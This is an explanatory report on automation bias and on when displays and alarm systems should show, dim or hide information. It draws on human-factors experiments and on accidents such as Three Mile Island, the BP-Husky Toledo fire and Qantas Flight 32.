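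Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. People using it gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6.2 fewer on the twelve where it failed. If an error on one of those twelve does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a routine error, people are better off without the aid. An aid that failed on one event in a hundred, instead of twelve, would be worth having until those errors were about 24 times as harmful. That assumes people would catch its failures at the same rate, which is optimistic because rarer failures give them less reason to keep checking.

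People who used the aid underestimated its reliability, so simple overconfidence doesn't explain their errors. The aid gave notice of 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%, and they still missed events it failed to report. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. The aid didn't make the task feel easier or improve tracking with the joystick.

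### Getting people to check

In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tried several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. Others heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

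None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding a co-pilot didn't help, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they had little chance to watch the gauges. The explanation reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59. Telling people that they must check, or reminding them on the screen, made no significant difference.

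Reminders shown beside instructions were unlikely to prevent omission errors, because the unannounced events came with no instruction. To catch those events, people had to keep checking the map and gauges without a prompt.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a related experiment with professional pilots in airline-style cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This comparison came from a later analysis of the data, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots also reported remembering cues they had expected but that were not there. A designer who asks operators after an incident whether they checked the raw data should therefore compare their answers with a recording.

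The Navy users in the dimming experiment did check. They had experience of air defence, which the students lacked, so they may have known which ratings to doubt. It may also have helped that they had no joystick task demanding constant attention. The displays may have mattered too. A dimmed aircraft stays on the map, where users can spot-check it at any time, but when the students' aid failed to announce a gauge in the red zone, they had ten seconds to notice it before the needle returned to normal. No experiment has separated the effect of the display from the other explanations.

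## Should a system withhold information it judges irrelevant?

The officer can still spot-check aircraft that the system dims, but not those it filters off her map. A designer who chooses filtering must believe that the officer is better off without some true information. This seems odd at first, because she could ignore whatever she didn't need.

### Why more information can make a decision worse

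Decision theory supports that first impression. An ideal reasoner, who draws every correct inference instantly, can't expect to lose by receiving free information. She changes her action only if the information reveals a better one, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) starts from this result and explains why it doesn't settle how to design a display. A computer can easily show data it already holds, but the data takes people time to read and, in a crisis, confuses them. The paper cites one study in which people worked faster without irrelevant information, and another in which people surrounded by distractions could reason about only two ideas at once.

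Technology gives people access to more and more data, but their ability to interpret it has not kept up. Woods and colleagues call this the data availability paradox and quote two operators to illustrate it. After lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, a controller said that all the alarm lights had come on and were no help in finding out what had gone wrong. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator wanted to throw away the alarm panel.

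The case for filtering rests on the operator's limits. If an officer needs four minutes to read about forty aircraft, a filter that shows her only ten cuts that to one minute. Whether saving three minutes justifies hiding the other thirty depends on what she would have done with the information about them.

### Weighing an item against the time it takes to read

Horvitz and Barry developed a way to calculate this for Vista, a system that helped flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. If a problem appeared while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing with a failing engine could destroy the Shuttle, but halting too early could leave it short of the speed it needed and force it to ditch in the ocean.

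The method treats an item of data as hidden and estimates how much better the decision would be if the display revealed it:

1. A diagnostic model, which Horvitz and Barry call the gold standard, uses all the data in the computer to estimate the probability of each possible fault.
2. The software works out which action an expert would choose from the data already on the display.
3. It works out which action the expert would choose with the extra item as well.
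4. It scores both actions using the probabilities from the first step.

The difference between the two scores is the expected value of revealed information. A net version also subtracts the harm done by the delay while the expert reads the item.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuel pressure reading falls during a burn. From the main display, an expert would put the chance of a real engine failure at 60% and of a faulty sensor at 40%. Continuing with a failing engine carries a loss of 100 units, halting a healthy one carries a loss of 40, and the right choice carries none. The expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60 for continuing and 0.4 × 40 = 16 for halting, so the engineer halts.

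The computer also has a plot of the reading over the last minute, which shows a regular wave that a failing sensor can produce. Given the plot, the chance of a real engine failure drops to 10%. The expected loss is now 10 for continuing and 36 for halting, so an engineer who sees the plot continues. Based on all the data, seeing the plot improves the decision by 36 − 10 = 26 units.

If the plot takes ten seconds to read and each second of delay loses one unit of value, its net value is 16 and the software should show it. If each second loses three units, the net value is −4 and the software should leave it out. An item that wouldn't change the action has no value by this measure, even if it would make the engineer more confident.

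Horvitz and Barry also extended the method to people who don't decide as an expert would. This version, the expected value of displayed information, uses the probability that the person will take each action. A trainee who understood the wave only half the time would gain 13 units from the plot, or 3 after subtracting one unit for each of the ten seconds. To predict what trainees would believe, their trainers removed the subtler distinctions from the expert model.

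The calculation also shows a limit of the argument about free information. Before seeing more information, an ideal reasoner can expect it to help on average, but a particular true item can still mislead her if the display omits the item that explains it. If an engineer was about to continue the burn, a second low reading from the same faulty sensor might persuade him to halt, so the reading would have negative value even if it took no time to read.

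The result therefore depends heavily on the gold-standard model. One use Horvitz and Barry suggest is to search for the smallest set of data that would lead to the action the model prefers. This is efficient when the model is right, but if it is wrong, the display will tend to omit data that favour a different action, and even an engineer who reasons carefully can make the same mistake as the model. Horvitz and Barry suggest combining this search with easy access to the other readings, and they wanted later systems to allow for gaps in their own models.

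Finding the best set of items also requires a lot of computation. Twenty readings can form more than a million sets, so Horvitz and Barry propose shortcuts such as valuing one item at a time. That shortcut fails for items that matter only together. If two readings would change the action together but neither would alone, each gets a value of zero, and the software may hide both.

Vista was less restrictive than a strict filter, because engineers could call up any information by hand. The display summarised each group of engines in a panel and expanded the panel to show more detail when a problem seemed likely. The panels kept their relative positions. The prototype of the next version used the calculated values to choose which data to highlight in colour. Horvitz and Barry call this a more conservative use of the method than removing data. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic,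 but give no measurements of the engineers' decisions. The net value also depends on how much clutter delays people, a question they left to future psychological research.

### Wind alarms on the railway

In *Seeing the woods for the trees*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2017) measured how long people took to handle simulated railway wind alarms with more and less information. They trained 31 students who had no experience of alarm systems. The students first judged whether each of 24 alarms was genuine by comparing the gust's speed with a table of thresholds. They then cleared another 16 alarms by setting a speed limit that depended on the type of train. In the 30 seconds between alarms, they looked for certain faults in a maintenance log.

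Each student saw one of three amounts of information. Ten had only what the task required, such as the location, the gust speed and the relevant table. Another ten also had ice alarms and, for the first task, wind alarms in other places. The remaining eleven had further information that might help them predict later alarms, such as the gust speed at a neighbouring weather station.

| Information shown | Mean time to judge an alarm | Mean time to clear an alarm | Mean errors in judging | Mean errors in clearing |
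|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the task required | 4.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Wider context added | 5.9 seconds | 10.0 seconds | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Predictive information added | 8.4 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The extra information had a large and statistically significant effect on clearing times (*p* < 0.001). Neither the time taken to judge alarms nor the errors in judging them differed significantly between the groups. However, the average judging time doubled, and each group had only about ten people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the extra information did no harm. Performance on the maintenance log hardly varied.

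Dadashi and colleagues conclude that people perform better when they see only information that matches their task. That is clearly true of speed. The number of errors in clearing also differed significantly between groups, but the group with the least information did not make the fewest errors.

The students' comments help explain the delays. Everyone in the second group looked at the optional information, and one of them said "there is an option there and you just want to use it". An operator may therefore spend time on an item merely because it is available, so the fact that people can ignore data is a weak reason for adding it.

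However, the ice alarms make the comparison less fair. Dadashi and colleagues advised the students who had this information to consider it when clearing alarms, and a place with both wind and ice needed a different speed limit. This extra step may explain some of the first group's speed advantage. The first group couldn't know about the ice, and presumably nobody counted ignoring it as an error. On a real railway, a limit set in under four seconds from the wind alone might be too high for an icy track.

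It is also hard to say what added nearly six seconds. For clearing alarms, the description of the displays lists the same items for the second and third groups, although students in the third group mentioned route information too.

Dadashi and colleagues expect the same pattern among railway operators but say this needs testing. An experienced operator might check for ice at a glance, or know when ice couldn't matter. They advise designers to ask experts what would happen if the display no longer showed a particular item. A railway expert asked this about the ice alarms would probably object to removing them.

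### What a filter cannot know in advance

The expert's objection would be one case of a broader argument against filtering. Woods and colleagues examine data overload as a workload bottleneck, as clutter, and as the difficulty of finding what is significant when nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative. A designer can reduce clutter by displaying less, but removing items solves the last problem only if the software can already tell which ones matter.

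They illustrate this with a print-out from a radio telescope in Ohio that astronomers were using to look for signals from intelligent life. The print-out had 50 columns, one for each radio channel. Every 12 seconds the computer added a character to each column to show how far the signal stood above the background, using letters for strengths above 9. In August 1977 Jerry Ehman noticed the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column, representing strengths of 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

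The astronomers needed the weaker values as well as the striking peak of 30. The signal rose and fell as it would if the telescope's antenna were sweeping past a fixed point in the sky, so the source was very probably among the stars. It appeared in only one column, so it covered a narrow band of frequencies. A steady source would have appeared again a few minutes later, when the telescope's second beam reached the same point, but this one didn't. A filter that kept only strengths above 20 would have shown the 26 and the 30 but removed most of the evidence that made them interesting.

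Somebody could now write a filter for that pattern. But radio astronomers have also noticed patterns that nobody was looking for, including one that turned out to come from pulsars, which were unknown at the time.

The print-out is a weaker argument for showing everything to an operator in a hurry. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that reading it took great expertise, and that even experts often miss important things in such data. Ehman also had plenty of time to study it, while the air-defence officer may have three minutes. The example shows that a filter can remove important information, but not that the officer would have found that information in time without the filter.

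A filter's mistakes are also hard to learn from. An officer who sees that the software has dimmed a suspicious aircraft may complain and get the rule changed, but she is unlikely to find out about a hidden one unless it does something harmful. The filter in the earlier calculation hides one hostile aircraft in five, but only about one in 25,000 of the aircraft it hides is hostile. Crews could therefore work for years without seeing it fail, and their trust in it would grow even if nobody had tested it on hostile aircraft.

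People don't reliably use their own knowledge to fill in what a system leaves out. In St. John's experiment with lists of possible actions, naval officers ordered milder actions toward aircraft assumed to be commercial when the list left out the stronger actions, though they knew they could order any action.

### Is access to the raw data enough?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens take a middle position in their 2000 paper. They accept a high level of automation in acquiring and analysing information if the operator can still reach the raw data. In practice, the system would highlight the important items and leave the others available.

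Some evidence suggests that a display can provide much of the benefit of selection without removing anything. In the dimming experiment, naval users responded 25% faster even though every aircraft stayed on the map. They also kept checking the software's ratings.

But people may not check information even when it is available. Skitka's students could see accurate gauges and a map throughout their simulated flight but still missed more than two of the six events that their aid failed to announce. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, similarly found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The size of the effect depended on the cues' reliability. Highlighting can therefore cause some of the same misses as filtering.

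These experiments show that accessible raw data make correction possible, but they don't show that accessible data make high automation safe. They also didn't compare highlighting or dimming with a display that removed the same items, so they can't show how much worse filtering would be. "Accessible" could also mean in plain view, in faint grey or three menus away. The naval users had data in plain view and in faint grey, and Skitka's students had data in plain view, so we can learn little from their results about data behind menus.

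Defenders of filtering can reply that every sensor and screen already filters. A radar has a maximum range, and TCAS, the airliner collision avoidance system, usually leaves out traffic far above or below the aircraft. The telescope's computer reduced each channel to one character every 12 seconds, after allowing for the background. When a radio link is too slow to carry all the data, somebody has to decide what to send, and Horvitz and Barry suggest also using their method to make that decision. Process plants and hospitals routinely suppress some alarms.

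The reply is correct, and it rules out a ban on all filtering, but some filters are still more acceptable than others. The officer knows her radar's range, which doesn't depend on how the software classifies an aircraft, and she can ask another ship about aircraft further away. A threat filter may remove an aircraft at any distance for reasons she can't see, and restore it a minute later.

A better test is whether the operator can predict what is missing. Some sensors also fail this test. A radar that discards slow-moving returns to filter out waves and birds may also discard a hovering helicopter. An operator who doesn't know about this setting will assume that nothing is flying where the screen is blank.

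### When hiding an item is worthwhile

A simple model with invented numbers helps to show what the choice depends on. The expected cost of one item on a display is

*c* + *p* × *m* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the attention it takes, *p* is the chance that it matters, *m* is the chance that the operator overlooks it if it does, and *L* is the loss if she overlooks it. Suppose that *L* is 10,000. The last three columns give the expected cost for three values of *p*.

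| Treatment | *c* | *m* | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 2 | 0.2 | **4.0** | 2.2 | 2.02 |
| Dimmed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | **0.9** | 0.54 |
| Hidden | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | **0.1** |

Showing the item is best when it has one chance in a thousand of mattering, dimming is best at one in ten thousand, and hiding is best at one in a hundred thousand. Dimming becomes better than showing when the chance falls below about one in 1,300, and hiding becomes better than dimming below one in 12,000. At one in ten thousand, dimming is only slightly better than hiding. The two would be equally good there if people overlooked half of the important dimmed items instead of 40%.

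The loss *L* matters as much as the probability, and it is much harder to agree on. For the filter with one hostile aircraft in 25,000 hidden ones, the expected loss is 0.4 for hiding an aircraft, 0.66 for dimming it and 2.08 for showing it. Hiding is therefore the best option in the model, even though the filter hides a fifth of all attackers. This result depends on setting *L* at 10,000, which is only 5,000 times the loss assigned to attending to one aircraft, and no navy would give up a ship to save 5,000 glances. With *L* at a million, the expected loss is 40 for hiding, 16.5 for dimming and 10 for showing, so showing becomes the best option.

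The model also treats each item separately, which becomes unrealistic when there are many. Every bright aircraft makes the others harder to find, so *m* rises with the number on the screen. Suppose the display has ten aircraft with *p* at 0.001, and showing thirty unlikely ones as well raises the chance of overlooking each of the ten from 0.2 to 0.3. This adds an expected loss of 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 units, on top of what the model counts for the attention the thirty take up. This is a reason to dim or hide more aircraft than the table suggests.

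Other effects of large numbers favour showing more. If the software hides a thousand items that each have one chance in 100,000 of mattering, and the chances are independent, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them matters. But the chances may not be independent, because a single wrong assumption, such as that only airliners use a certain airfield, could hide a whole group of attackers at once. The loss from missing six aircraft in a coordinated attack may be far more than six times the loss from missing one. The model also does not account for two readings that matter only in combination, and neither does the shortcut of valuing one item at a time.

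Misjudging *p* has lopsided consequences. Showing an item that should have been hidden wastes at most two units, while hiding one that should have been shown can cost up to 10,000. Suppose the software puts *p* at 0.00001 for an aircraft that looks like an airliner. It is right about 99% of such aircraft, but the other 1% belong to a type that hostile pilots imitate, for which *p* is really 0.02. The average is then

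0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00021.

At that value, hiding gives a loss of 2.1, dimming 1.3 and showing 2.4. A small chance that the software is badly wrong is therefore enough to make dimming a better choice than hiding. Designers should check how often the software misjudges the items it rates lowest, because it may do so often even if its average accuracy is excellent.

The other values can change during use. If officers never see a dimmed aircraft turn out to matter, they may stop looking at dimmed aircraft, which pushes *m* towards 1 and removes the advantage of dimming. Officers may also learn of a hidden aircraft in another way, such as a radio call from another ship, so *m* for hiding can be somewhat below 1. Nobody has measured these values in a real combat information centre, and the model is more useful for identifying which values a decision depends on than for making the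 decision.

### Designs between showing and hiding

A designer can also reduce the harm of hiding information. The following designs all remove Track 23 from the main map, but they differ in how the officer can find it.

| Design | What she still sees | How she could find Track 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Access on request | A button | Press it and search |
| Count of hidden items | "30 hidden" | Notice that the number is odd, then search |
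| Collapsed list | A heading and a number for each group | Open the right group |
| Rule set by the officer | The aircraft her rule allows, and the rule itself | Realise that the rule excludes it |
| Automatic return | Nothing until a condition changes | Wait for the software to restore it |

Access on request helps least when nothing else prompts the operator to look. Suppose she presses the button one time in ten when Track 23 matters, and finds the aircraft in four out of five of those times. She still overlooks it 92% of the time, barely better than with a permanent filter. Pressing the button also interrupts her work, and searching takes time.

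A count of hidden aircraft takes up almost no space and gives the operator some reason to ask about them. If the count rises from 30 to 36, six more aircraft are hidden, because they arrived or their ratings changed. But the count would stay at 30 if Track 23 turned toward the ship and remained hidden, or if one hidden aircraft left as another arrived.

Collapsed lists give the officer more information to work with, but how much depends on how the designer forms the groups. Grouping by raw readings rather than by the software's verdict lets her use more of the knowledge that the software lacks. Track 23 is hard to find under the heading "probable airliners" because the heading repeats the software's mistake. It is much easier to find under the name of its airfield, because she has read the note about fighters there and knows which group to open.

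An operator can most easily predict what is missing when she sets the filtering rules herself, at least at first. If she hides everything above 30,000 feet, an aircraft that descends below that height reappears without the software having to assess its relevance. But she may leave the rule on after she no longer needs it, and the officer who takes over the next watch may not know about it. The display should keep showing the rule, and it could cancel the rule when the watch changes.

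Returning withheld information automatically requires the least work from the operator. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes an example from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army research programme for a future attack and scout helicopter. The cockpit software chose map symbols to suit the crew's current task. On the way to an area, the map showed routes and other navigation symbols. When an unexpected threat appeared, the software generally replaced these with symbols for the threat and its range. It restored the navigation symbols for the flight out.

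The software worked out the task from its sensors and the crew's actions, such as evasive manoeuvres. Because the software could be wrong, the designers gave each pilot four small buttons that displayed its current assumptions about what the crew and the system were doing. A pilot could press a button to correct the assumption it displayed, and could also turn off any of the automatic display changes.

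Eight pilots in four crews flew long simulated missions with and without the associate. They rated their workload at an average of 46 points with it and 57 without it, a significant difference. They could have turned off the automatic display changes at any time, but all eight left them on. They reported correcting the software's choice of symbols less often than its other display changes.

These results show that pilots will accept a display that removes and restores symbols by itself, but they give much less evidence that it is safe. They come from pilots' ratings, and Miller and Hannen had not yet finished analysing the performance measurements. The associate also included planning aids and other functions, so the lower workload may have little to do with removing symbols. Pilots rarely made corrections, but this is ambiguous too, because they can't correct omissions they don't notice.

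The helicopter was also a favourable case because Army crews train in detailed procedures for most situations, so the software could use a list of tasks to predict what they would need. But pilots reported that the software sometimes switched to its threat response when they meant to fly past the threat. Under the display rules, that would tend to remove navigation symbols they still needed.

Such errors suggest that restoring an item shouldn't depend entirely on the judgement that removed it. If the software hides Track 23 because of its low threat score, and restores it only when the score rises, a wrong presumption about the aircraft's type can keep it hidden until it reaches the ship. A separate rule could restore any aircraft that turns toward the ship or comes within thirty miles, whatever its score. This would also bring back some harmless airliners, which would take the operator a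 few glances to check.

No rule of this kind would respond to the note on the whiteboard, because the aircraft's movement has not changed. The officer needs a way to tell the software that the airfield matters today, so that it restores Track 23 and every other aircraft that took off from there.

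## What has suppressing alarms and alerts done in practice?

Power plants, refineries, airliners and hospitals have suppressed alarms for decades. The cost model for hiding an item had to use invented numbers, and accidents and trials in these settings provide some of the evidence it lacked.

### Over a hundred alarms at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure but failed to close, letting cooling water escape from the reactor for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Engineers call this an alarm flood, where alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them.

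The alarm printer, meant to help operators reconstruct what had happened, ran more than an hour behind events and lost information when it jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so even on a quiet day operators had to spot a new alarm among at least 52 others.

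Besides facing a flood of alarms, the operators misread a light on the panel. It showed that the control system had sent the relief valve a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they didn't heed other indications that it hadn't. They also worried that the reactor's cooling system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

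Suppression would have made the control room quieter, but it might not have helped the operators find the leak. Suppose a rule silences every alarm that doesn't matter while the relief valve is shut. If the software infers the valve's position from the signal to close, as the operators did, it will silence the alarms that could have exposed the mistake. Regulators had also concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small leaks, so engineers ranking the plant's alarms in 1978 would probably have given priority to those for large breaks.

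As at Three Mile Island, the control system at a refinery in Wales gave a false valve reading before an explosion in 1994. It showed the valve as open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE. HSE also found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective.

### Removing, ranking and suppressing

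Plants now try to prevent alarm floods by reviewing their alarms in advance, a process called rationalisation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a chemical engineers' institution, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that calls for no action shouldn't be an alarm. A team of experts from several disciplines reviews the alarms and records the reason for each one.

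Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so many plants start with the "bad actors", which go off often and needlessly. A tank whose level hovers at the alarm limit may set off the same alarm every few seconds. Engineers can stop this by delaying the alarm briefly or by making it reset only when the level has dropped clearly below the limit. With either change, the alarm still goes off if the level stays above the limit.

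The team also gives each alarm a priority. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. According to the guide, if many more are high, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly.

State-based suppression silences alarms that are irrelevant to the plant's current operating mode. A low-flow alarm matters when a pump should be running but is a nuisance when the operator has just switched the pump off. Engineers write a rule for each state in advance, and the software applies it whenever the plant enters that state. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which silences it for a limited time.

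The guide's targets come from the international standard IEC 62682, the American standard ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of engineering companies.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | All three |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | IEC and ISA |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | IEC and ISA |
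| Alarms active for a long period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | IEC and ISA |
| | Under 10 | EEMUA |

At an average of one alarm every ten minutes, the operator has time to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover before the next alarm. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it falls below five in ten minutes.

These figures are conventions for large plants with a central control room. The agreement between the documents is weaker support than it looks because, according to IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the IEC adapted its first edition from the ISA standard and tried to stay consistent with EEMUA's guidance. The 2022 edition made only minor technical changes. The table uses an older edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* than the 2024 one.

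### What the counts leave out

Rationalisation can reduce the number of alarms. Processing Magazine's *Emerson helps Rompetrol cut refinery alarms by more than 95%* reports that a Romanian refinery cut its alarms from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. The figures come from Emerson, which sold the refinery the monitoring software.

A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so 50,000 alarms still average about 12 per period across the refinery. That would meet the target if twelve operators shared them equally. The lower count doesn't show whether operators now catch more problems, since deleting useful alarms would also reduce it. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* argues that a plant should check that each alarm is needed, and that alarm counts will then reach acceptable levels without being managed directly.

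In the 12 hours before the fatal 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, 3,712 alarms went off at a position normally staffed by one person, compared with the 72 that the target would have allowed. The count comes from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

That evening, liquid naphtha was overflowing from a tower into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10 p.m., coloured to show its high priority. The control room didn't radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm had gone off for an even higher level. The console received 55 alarms in that time, or about one every nine seconds. The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms had delayed the response, and noted that ranking alarms by priority may not work when an operator is overwhelmed.

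The recommended priorities would not have solved this. In its worst ten minutes, the console received 281 alarms. If 5% had been high priority, the operator would have faced 14 urgent alarms in that time, which is a flood even with all the other alarms hidden.

A better remedy than an alarm would have been software that automatically closed the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. The CSB found that such a device would have stopped the overflow without operator action. A hazard review may have deleted a plan for this software during the unit's design. CSB records show that since the accident, the refinery has measured its alarm floods daily and monthly and reviewed each console that exceeds a set rate.

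### Who switches off an alarm

If engineers don't suppress nuisance alarms selectively, operators may turn off every alarm. Before a fatal gas-well blowout near Pryor, Oklahoma, in 2018, both the day and night drillers had turned off the rig's entire alarm system, and gas entered the well without the crew noticing. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* quotes the investigators' finding that the system would otherwise have sounded excessive non-critical alarms during the last 14 hours, because it had not been designed for the rig's different operations.

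Most of the alarms in the hours before the blowout would have been irrelevant, so the drillers' annoyance was reasonable. But the only convenient way to stop the irrelevant alarms also removed the few that mattered. The CSB asked the two main suppliers of drilling data systems to let crews switch between sets of alarms preset for each operation.

In a well-run plant, the rationalisation team decides which alarms to suppress by design, and the operator decides which to shelve. The IEC standard requires records of shelving, and has provisions for displaying shelved and suppressed alarms, reviewing alarms at shift changes and checking for unauthorised suppression. An operator can therefore find out which alarms have been shelved or suppressed.

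These provisions help only if somebody looks. At the plant in ISA's article, the alarm horn had been disabled since commissioning because of the flood of nuisance alarms. People discover other mistakes through alarm counts, audits or accidents. The alarm printer's record of the Three Mile Island accident was incomplete, but investigators were lucky that the reactor's manufacturer had left a temporary data recorder connected after start-up.

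### Keeping quiet during take-off

Airliners suppress some warnings according to the phase of flight. On an Airbus A320, the warning system inhibits less important alerts from 80 knots on the take-off run until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet or has been airborne for two minutes. It inhibits them again on landing, from 800 feet until the aircraft slows to 80 knots. An engine fire warning still appears, and the display shows the pilots a memo while alerts are inhibited.

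The A320 suppresses alerts for minor faults during the high-speed part of takeoff because stopping then is dangerous. A pilot who brakes hard at 130 knots because of a minor fault may run off the end of the runway, when it would have been safer to take off and deal with the fault in the air. Suppressing these alerts also makes the remaining ones more informative. Airbus tells A320 pilots to treat any warning that appears in this period as significant.

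The US certification rule on flight crew alerts, section 25.1322, requires manufacturers to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary. If pilots can silence a faulty alert that interferes with flying, the aircraft must show them unmistakably that they have done so. On the A320, pilots can cancel a spurious caution for the rest of the flight, but the status page lists it and they can bring it back.

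The manufacturer decides which alerts to inhibit, and pilots can't change this in flight. But the inhibition is short. It ends automatically, based only on speed, height and time, and an alert then appears if the fault is still there.

Even a rule this simple can fail if the aircraft enters a state that the designers didn't expect. The stall warning on the Airbus A330 depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. These are unreliable at very low speeds, so the software rejected their readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. That is harmless on the ground. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. During the stall, the aircraft slowed so much that the warning stopped, even though it was still stalled. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back.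 France's accident investigators thought this might have confused the crew.

Software can also suppress a needed alarm when it misidentifies the equipment's state. Airliners warn pilots who start to take off with the wing flaps in the wrong position, but the warning works only on the ground. In 2008 it did not sound as Spanair Flight 5022 began its take-off from Madrid with its flaps retracted, and 154 people died in the crash. Investigators suspected a faulty relay that signalled to several systems whether the aircraft was airborne, but they couldn't prove it.

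Accident investigators found both failures because they had flight recordings and wreckage to examine. Pilots on ordinary flights never stalled, so they had little chance of discovering the A330's 60-knot rule.

### Fifty minutes of messages on Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft was passing 7,000 feet, too high for take-off inhibition, which suppresses alerts during take-off, to block the messages that followed.

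On Airbus aircraft, a system called ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring) lists faults and shows the steps for handling each one. In one incident, it first showed a message that an engine was overheating. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the first officer then saw a fire warning for a second or two before the display returned to the overheat message and restarted a 30-second wait. The crew tried to discharge the engine's two fire extinguishers but got no confirmation that either had worked, because damaged wiring had cut off the indication.

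The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the captain flew a holding pattern while the crew worked through the messages. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes, but the messages took about 50. During that time, they kept checking the remaining fuel and reviewing the decision to stay in the air.

The crew also didn't do everything ECAM proposed. Several messages concerned the fuel system, and they decided against transferring more fuel because they didn't know whether the system was intact. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. On the way, a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the view from a tail camera, which showed fuel leaking. Looking out of the window gave the crew a much better idea of the leak than ECAM's list of faults had.

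The large number of messages masked an alert that designers hadn't meant to suppress. Cabin crew who had seen the damage used the emergency call, which sounds a horn in the cockpit, but the pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. The ATSB judged that this didn't make the flight unsafe but did delay potentially important information. A more distinctive sound or fewer warnings might have helped.

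The crew landed safely an hour and fifty minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Their success is only modest evidence that pilots can cope with such a list. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two check captains and a relief pilot. The autopilot still worked, and the crew had time to spare. Two pilots with a fire they couldn't put out might have needed ECAM to show them the three or four messages that affected their landing.

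Nobody can fully reconstruct how the crew worked through the messages. The flight data survived, but a log of alerts doesn't show how people interpreted them. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and it recorded over the engine failure because it kept running after landing, when one engine wouldn't shut down. The ATSB said the lost recording would have been extremely useful for studying the crew's response and the exact sequence of messages.

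### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software has a less dramatic version of the same problem. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a match in its table of known dangers, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole increases the effect of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, so a patient who takes both may bleed. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by giving a reason.

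*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and colleagues (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. That doesn't mean doctors are usually wrong to override them, since a patient flagged for a drug interaction, for example, may have taken both drugs safely for years.

Override rates are also a poor guide to which alerts a hospital can remove. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 157,000 alerts and included a review of whether a sample of the overrides were appropriate.

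| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that removed alerts based only on how often doctors overrode them would treat the allergy and kidney alerts the same. It would lose little by removing many of the allergy alerts, but the kidney alerts were usually right even though doctors ignored them.

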